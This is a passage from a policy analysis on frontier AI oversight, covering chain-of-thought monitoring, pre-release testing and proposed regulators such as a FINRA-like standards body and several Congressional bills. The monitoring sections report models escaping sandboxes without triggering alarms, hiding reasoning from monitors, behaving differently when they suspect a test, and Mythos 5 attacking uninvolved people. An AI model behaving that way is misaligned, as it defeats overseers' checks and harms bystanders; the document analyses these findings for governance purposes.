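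No law yet makes developers inspect readable reasoning, but Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed something close to that. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested an American standards body that would assess models for best practices, including human-readable text that helps people understand a model's reasoning. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but frontier models would later have to pass the assessment before release in the United States.

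Such a rule could still favour one lab over another, depending on who must be able to read the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can return raw reasoning to customers, while OpenAI gives them only summaries. Google displays the full text in one of its tools but not through its programming interface. OpenAI would therefore have to change more than Anthropic to meet a requirement to show customers raw reasoning. OpenAI has reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

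### Whether the method still works

In May 2026, AISI published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on interviews with 25 experts and a review of the research. It concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked well, but identified more than twenty ways they could get worse. The experts disagreed about whether developers would move to models that reason in internal numerical states instead of text.

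The labs have since reported some of this deterioration themselves, in disclosures collected in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). OpenAI reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Journalists have reported that Astra's design lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it out, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

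On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that AISI's tests also showed a weakening in many of the properties that make models easy to monitor, in some cases faster than the team had anticipated. The Chinese news site ifeng gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

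Another experiment tested a possible substitute, a monitor that reads only a model's actions. Researchers asked models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards turned off, still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated actions. Still, if readable reasoning disappeared, developers would fall back on a method that is getting weaker.

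Even text that people can read easily may mislead them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a real incident in which Mythos 5, during a security test at AISI, tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. A monitor that trusted this reasoning might have mistaken an attack for a harmless exercise.

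### Whether pre-release tests still work

A related problem with behavioural tests before release is that a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't necessarily change what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the effect by examining Mythos 5.2's internal computations during an automated audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored high enough to suggest that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave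 better or worse.

These findings cast more doubt on good test results than on bad ones. If a model behaves well while suspecting a test, evaluators learn little about what it would do elsewhere. But Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. In their experiments, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people.

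AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. If a legislature required either method today, the method would work, but there is good reason to expect that it would later need replacing.

### What a rule would do if the method failed

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for monitoring a model's readable reasoning. The model must produce the text and need it to solve hard problems, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect what the model is computing. A monitor reading the text must then catch harmful behaviour, and catch it better than by watching actions alone. An auditor can easily check that a model writes in plain English, but finding out whether the text reflects the model's computation takes careful experiments.

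A rule that only required developers to inspect their models' readable reasoning could still look successful after the method had stopped working. A developer would run its monitor, find nothing and pass its audit. Officials might learn of the failure only after an accident, and the developer could then point to its perfect compliance record. A voluntary practice can also give false comfort, but the developer is free to drop it and spend the money on a better method.

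A rule requiring labs to monitor their models' reasoning might even make that monitoring ineffective. If regulators penalised a lab whenever its models' reasoning contained suspicious statements, the lab could protect itself by training the models not to write them. In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher cited a colleague's finding that using the monitor's verdict as a training reward makes a model harder to monitor. The model can learn to hide its intentions while still acting on them. Labs know about this risk, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises them, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice", but a badly written law would give them a financial reason to ignore that advice.

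If a new design produced no readable reasoning, its developer couldn't comply with a requirement to inspect that reasoning, so the requirement would amount to a ban on the design. That could be a mistake if the new model was easier to oversee by other means, such as examining its internal computations. Taylor found that simple techniques of this kind were coming into use, but that advanced ones were not ready to replace readable reasoning if developers lost it.

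But the rule could also be intended to ban models whose reasoning people can't read. Delaney and colleagues describe a coordination problem: everyone may be better off if developers keep building readable models, but a developer that does so may lose to a competitor with a cheaper design. They call the cost of staying readable, weighed against the benefit to society, the "monitorability tax". If the alternative design cut running costs by 2%, a law could keep every developer on readable models at little cost. If it cut them by half, developers would have strong reasons to fight the law or move elsewhere. Keeping the required oversight method isn't harmful lock-in if the alternative is models that nobody can oversee.

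The text alone would not be enough to enforce such a rule, because a model could write a readable summary while doing most of its thinking elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) would have companies report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can perform without leaving readable intermediate steps. Companies would also publish what evidence would convince them that a new design was no harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman describe another proposal, by Shah and Dragan, that would require a developer to prove that a new design is no harder to monitor before moving away from written reasoning. This burden of proof would keep out models that are harder to monitor without ruling out one that can be overseen another way.

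### The case against expecting lock-in

Almost none of this has happened yet, and the text of current law gives good reasons to think it won't. Under the American state laws, a developer could stop inspecting its models' readable reasoning as long as it updated its framework. The EU code lists the technique as only one of several options.

The labs also say they want this flexibility. Anthropic has asked for standards that can adapt "as consensus best practices emerge". Lehane wrote for OpenAI that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". Labs have a commercial reason to want flexibility, because a lab that expects to change its model designs every year would take a serious risk by having its current methods written into law. It might be the first to want to abandon them.

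Outside researchers Davies and Bearman also deliberately avoid prescribing tests. They want labs to disclose five indicators of how well readable reasoning works, but leave the choice of tests to developers, as advised by about ten researchers they consulted, some of them at frontier labs. A developer could then adopt a better test without waiting for the requirement to change, and would find it harder to train its models to pass one particular test.

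The EU code goes further by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, so the legal duty changes with the science. It penalises a developer for keeping an outdated method, which is the opposite of the incentive in the worked example.

Recent events also support this side of the argument. OpenAI released Astra after reporting that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve the method. In 2026 this useful oversight method has been getting weaker, and no law protects it. Someone mainly concerned with safety could reasonably think that readable reasoning needs more lock-in.

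These arguments are convincing about the rules in force, but less so about rules that may follow. If a harmonised standard replaced the EU code and specified one way to monitor reasoning, it would offer stronger legal protection but less choice. Auditors could also narrow a flexible law in practice by accepting only the methods they knew.

### Keeping a required method up to date

Legislators who require a method can plan for its replacement, most simply by reviewing it on a fixed schedule. Hassabis proposes updating tests perhaps every quarter at first and retiring outdated ones. This helps when models have learned to pass a test, but frequent changes are expensive to follow, and a lab with a large compliance department will manage them more easily than a new company.

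A review also achieves little if the reviewers have no evidence or, as in California, can only recommend changes. A better clause would require developers to report when a required method misses something serious, and would let a regulator suspend the requirement without a new law. If the required method is monitoring a model's readable reasoning, developers could regularly test the monitor on transcripts in which they know the model misbehaved. If the monitor caught less than an agreed share of these cases, developers could no longer comply by using it alone.

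Legislators could also write an expiry date into the requirement, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This shifts the burden of proof to the method's supporters, who would have to show that it still works. But a deadlocked legislature could let a good rule expire. An expiry date is safer if it applies only to the named technique and leaves in place a general duty to monitor effectively.

An equivalence clause needs no timetable, because it allows any method that performs as well as the required one. But as the worked example shows, it does little for a developer that has to guess whether the regulator will consider a method equivalent. The clause would work much better if the regulator gave binding answers in advance and its approvals covered several models.

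### Techniques and general approaches

Oversight rules could lock in a particular technique, so that developers had to keep inspecting readable reasoning, for example, even after a better method appeared. They could also lock in a general approach, such as relying on developers to test their own models before release, whatever tests they use. Most safeguards against lock-in help only with techniques. A state-of-the-art clause or a quarterly update can replace a weak test with a better one, but neither prompts anyone to ask whether the law should rely on testing before release.

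The general approach, in which labs write frameworks and test their own models, is more likely to become locked in than any particular test. Statutes require frameworks and release reports, so removing them would take new votes in several legislatures. The states have copied one another's wording, and OpenAI wants Congress to adopt it as well. Illinois will soon have auditors whose job is to check frameworks. The leading labs may disagree about which tests are best, but they all test their own models already, so none has much reason to campaign for a different system.

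There are already signs that oversight tied to a model's release may fall short. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did so during testing, when a duty to report by the day of release would not yet have applied. If models increasingly recognise tests, good results before release will also be weaker evidence of safety. So far, lawmakers and labs have responded by adding to this approach. For example, SB 53 requires summaries of risks from internal use, and OpenAI has asked for compulsory monitoring.

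This kind of lock-in may do less harm than being stuck with a bad technique, because the general approach leaves room for new methods and nobody has yet shown that another approach works better. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. By Arthur's standard, an approach that survives for lack of a better one isn't locked in. It would become locked in if examining a model's internal computations became a more reliable guide to its behaviour than testing it, but the law still gave developers credit mainly for testing.

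## Who should write the tests and judge the results

Frontier labs still choose and run most of the tests that the law requires of them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed giving much of that work to an outside American standards body. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

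### How a FINRA for AI would work

The standards body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as frontier-class. Developers would hand over these models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, with help from federal agencies and national laboratories on national security. Once the procedure had proved effective, developers could release a frontier-class model in the United States only if it passed.

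The labs would have the most influence at the start, because they would help develop the first tests and supply most of the money. Later, the body would write its own tests and keep them hidden so that developers could not train their models to do well on them. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said independent experts should hold a majority on the board, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community.

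Hassabis expects compulsory testing to follow "quickly" once the procedure works, but the body would only "eventually" write its own tests. If compulsory testing came first, every developer would have to pass tests that the incumbents had helped to design. Congress could avoid this by making a test compulsory only after the body had written its own version to replace the one it developed with the labs.

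The effect on new developers is harder to predict. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt, but a small lab would lose its exemption once one of its models reached the threshold, regardless of the lab's earnings. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. But a new lab might save money if the standards body ran expensive tests that the lab would otherwise have to build.

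Hassabis's competitors praised the plan. Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Even David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. This is some evidence that the plan would not particularly favour Google's methods, but the people who praised it mostly run or advise established companies. Company leaders also disagree about who should have the final say. Amodei prefers a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that could block releases from the day it opened, while Altman has proposed an international forum that would certify companies and countries.

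### FINRA's record

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes several complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of serving the brokerage firms that fund it more than the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply.

FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labeled no firms in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises law firms on securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding misconduct, but it based its count on public records of complaints and regulatory action.

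All these complaints are about leniency, and none describes a large broker getting its own procedures written into the rules so that competitors had to copy them. FINRA's record therefore gives more reason to expect that an industry-funded AI regulator would be too lenient than that companies would steer its rules toward their own practices. Steering may still be a greater risk in AI, because a regulator that has to invent its tests from scratch depends more on the companies for ideas.

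*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, compares industry funding with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, giving the agencies a reason to be generous. FINRA tries to limit such conflicts by requiring public members of its board to outnumber industry members. The Council warns of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually neglects the public's priorities.

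The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. Without a date or condition for that change, labs could prolong a voluntary scheme for years by cooperating just enough to make a law seem unnecessary.

### What has happened to the plan

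The Trump administration was considering something similar within days. According to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator under the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The proposal would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, so they might have resisted tests that were too easy, but they would have had little reason to speak up for new AI developers.

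Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of 2026. The administration has since focused on the voluntary accord it reached with six companies in September. A task force chaired by the director of national intelligence oversees the work and adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The accord gives the labs more control than Hassabis's plan would. Each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor. Nobody outside the company has to approve the standards, so a lab could adopt its current practices as the standard and have an auditor confirm that it follows them. Stan reports that each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review whether the company is complying.

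### Testing by the government

A government could instead write the tests and run them itself. In its review of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology suggested that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than creating a new industry of private assessors.

CAISI, the federal testing centre, has the most experience of this in the United States. It has tested models since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 the government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But a presidential order in June gave CAISI no role. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity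 agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary review programme with AI developers.

Under this programme, a developer can give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The order rules out compulsory licensing (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers also work with the government to determine whether a model is covered, which gives them a say in the scope of the review as well as its method.

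The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August, then arranged to discuss it with senior representatives of leading companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it to the public. This made it harder for small developers to object to specific criteria.

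It is sensible for the government to keep its exact hacking tasks secret, because if it published them, developers could train their models on them and attackers might learn from them. But it could still publish what it was measuring, what result would cause concern and how a developer could appeal. Discussing the framework privately with the largest labs while hiding it from everybody else gives those labs an advantage without making the test much harder to game.

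The government also acted outside its own programme. In June it used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its best models, and the company temporarily disabled the models. Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating to restore them, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI hoped to avoid similar treatment, so it at first limited GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted.

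These interventions show that officials can overrule an incumbent, which an organisation funded by the incumbent might hesitate to do. But they are a poor model for a testing system. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) criticised the export order for relying on legally questionable powers and giving the company no due process. Such a system would be especially hard for a new lab, which couldn't read the requirements in advance and would probably have fewer contacts in Washington to ask.

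CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he used to work for Anthropic. Avoiding former lab employees reduces one risk of bias, but it also excludes many of the people who know how to test a frontier model.

The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October it planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the centre had to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Government testers can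 be independent of the labs and still depend on politicians, and outsiders can't judge their work unless they publish it.

### Three bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on outside evaluators. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, the House draft of June 2026, which Bullock analysed in detail. Under that draft, CAISI would license private organisations to assess developers' precautions. CAISI could also write rules on conflicts of interest, set minimum requirements for an assessment and revoke an evaluator's licence.

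Licensing is meant to stop evaluators from competing to be lenient. Suppose a strict evaluator charges $2 million and usually finds ten problems, while a lax one charges $1 million and finds two. If each problem costs the lab $500,000 to fix, the strict evaluation costs it $7 million in total and the lax one $2 million. A lab that cared only about cost would hire the lax evaluator, and the strict one would have to become more lenient or close. If the regulator occasionally repeated an evaluation and revoked the licence of any evaluator that missed obvious problems, a lax evaluator would risk losing all its customers. Illinois gives its officials no explicit power to make such rules, so Bullock expects auditors there to become less demanding over time.

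The draft would also let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks and model reports. Bullock cites xAI to show why this is needed. The company complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. A minimum standard would fix that, but it would also give the other labs a new way to influence the rules, since officials would naturally look at the better frameworks when deciding what to require. Labs don't always want this influence. Anthropic's leaked draft would have denied Commerce the power to set standards for evaluators or safe models.

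Bullock's main criticism of the auditing section was its weak enforcement. CAISI could penalise a developer for not hiring an evaluator or for withholding records, but a developer that hired one and handed over its records might not have to act on the findings. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act that followed in July would allow a model's development or deployment to be suspended. Like Anthropic's June proposal, it would also base coverage partly on spending on AI research and development, as a co-sponsor explains in Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

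Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. It is now the least prescriptive of three bills that Hashim and colleagues compared in December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act also relies on independent evaluators but would require the regulator's approval before each release.

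The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the labs the least say in how their models are judged. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use or release, and the models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require the developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

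That last power could produce rules that favor labs already using a particular method. If CAISI required a person to approve every change an AI agent makes to a model's training code, for instance, a lab that already did this would gain an advantage over one that used automated checks. If CAISI instead specified how many harmful changes had to be caught, both labs could keep their methods. The bill would leave this choice to public officials, but they would still need advice from people who had done the work, many of them at the labs.

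| Proposal or scheme | Who sets the standard | Who examines the models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | An auditor the company hires | No enforcement announced |
| June 2026 executive order | Federal agencies, in consultation with developers | Government evaluators | Nothing in the order |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, at first with the labs' help | The body and federal agencies | Failing the test, once it becomes compulsory |
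| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal safety standard | Independent evaluators | A government order |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent evaluators | Lack of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government | Government evaluators inside the company | A government order |

The stronger bills would also take longer to come into force. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Labs could release several generations of models in that time, and the tests might need rewriting before anyone had used them.

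### California's laws and competing private regulators

California's September 2026 laws on evaluators, which OpenAI endorsed, cover the designation of independent assessors and standards for AI auditors. Designation can protect the public if it stops a lab from hiring the assessor it expects to be most lenient. Shared auditing standards help new assessors learn what a proper audit involves, but they give whoever writes them a lot of influence. The Appia Foundation's planned criteria for assessors could become a convenient source for such standards.

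Some proposals would let several private regulators compete. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government license private bodies to certify developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, supports a similar idea. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and never changing them won't work. He prefers a "competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

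Competition among private regulators would make lock-in less likely. If one regulator insisted that people review samples of a model's logs, another could accept automated monitors that worked better, and developers could switch to it. A new lab with an unusual design would need to convince only one regulator instead of a committee.

The same freedom lets labs choose a lenient regulator. A regulator with five equally large customers would risk losing a fifth of its income if it gave one of them a failing result. Holding regulators responsible for outcomes would help with common failures, such as models that leak customers' data, but would do little about catastrophes, which are so rare that a careless regulator could go years without one. The government office that licenses regulators would have to check their work, so it would need much of the expertise that private regulation was supposed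 to let it do without.

### Hidden tests

The first premise, that a lab gains when the law copies its methods, is weaker if labs cannot see the tests in advance. Suppose an incumbent's model resists 95 of 100 attacks that the incumbent helped to write, but only 80 of 100 new ones. An entrant's model resists 88 in each set. The incumbent's model looks safer than the entrant's on the attacks the incumbent helped to write, but less safe on the new ones.

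Incumbents can influence what a regulator tests even if the questions are secret. If they persuaded it to test resistance to attacks because their models were good at it, the test would still measure what they wanted measured, even with new attacks. Secret tests are also hard for outside researchers to criticise, though the regulator could allow some scrutiny by publishing old tests once it has replaced them.

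The main difficulty for a regulator that writes its own tests is finding experts. It has to keep writing new tests as old ones leak or become too easy, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the people who can do this increasingly work for private companies. The regulator also needs a secure way to run the tests, since a lab that hosts the model on its own servers might record the questions.

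### Public money

Public funding mainly weakens the premise about access, because a lab can't threaten to withdraw money it doesn't provide. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Hassabis favours industry money because a testing body must pay for scarce specialists and a lot of computing power, and a legislature might approve too little or cut the budget after an election.

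The Council on Foreign Relations proposes using only neutral, non-industry money to decide what "safe" and "tested" mean, and having the labs pay for shared testing equipment. This protects the most sensitive decision at a modest cost, since a few dozen people can write a specification but running it on every new model takes expensive hardware. The split is imperfect because whoever builds the equipment can influence which tests are practical.

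A compulsory levy would be another way to take the labs' money without giving them a say over how the regulator spends it. A flat charge, like an equally divided New York fee, would weigh most on the newest labs, so the levy would have to be proportional to revenue.

### Balanced committees and disclosure

If labs hold only a minority of the seats on a committee, their access gives them less influence over the text of the rule. Giving other members a majority of the votes is not enough, though, because a few people with time to draft can do much of the writing, as happens on JTC 21. Consumer groups and small firms therefore also need paid time and technical help. FINRA's experience suggests checking members' interests again after their appointment. A more balanced committee will probably work more slowly, and it may make mistakes if it leaves out too many people who have tested frontier models.

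Requiring participants to disclose their employers, and consultants to disclose their clients, would have much smaller drawbacks, though some consultants might leave rather than name a client. A committee could then see, for example, that seven supporters of a proposal worked for the same company. Disclosure would not reduce a company's access, but researchers could use the disclosures, along with successive drafts, to test the third premise.

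### Standards written by the Commission

Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham and Patricia Shaw of Beyond Reach Consulting accept that private bodies work well when a standard makes products compatible or provides minimum protection for health and safety. When a standard raises serious political disagreement or sets a provider's interests against other people's, they want the European Commission to preside over the drafting of "common specifications" in a more open process (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*). Yeung argued that JTC 21's missed deadline gave the Commission an opportunity to step in.

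Under this proposal, writing the first draft in a private committee would no longer give a company such an advantage, which weakens the third premise. The Commission could also act when a private committee was deadlocked or unwilling to replace an outdated method. But it would have to decide which standards were political enough for the second procedure, and Yeung and Shaw call for more work on those criteria. For example, a standard on log formats might look purely technical but rule out a competitor's monitoring system.

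Public drafting would also need more technical staff and time for open consultation. It would not end the labs' influence, since the Commission also organised the code of practice, and that process included separate workshops for model providers. Common specifications would improve on that process only if the Commission published the companies' requests with each draft and explained which ones it had accepted.
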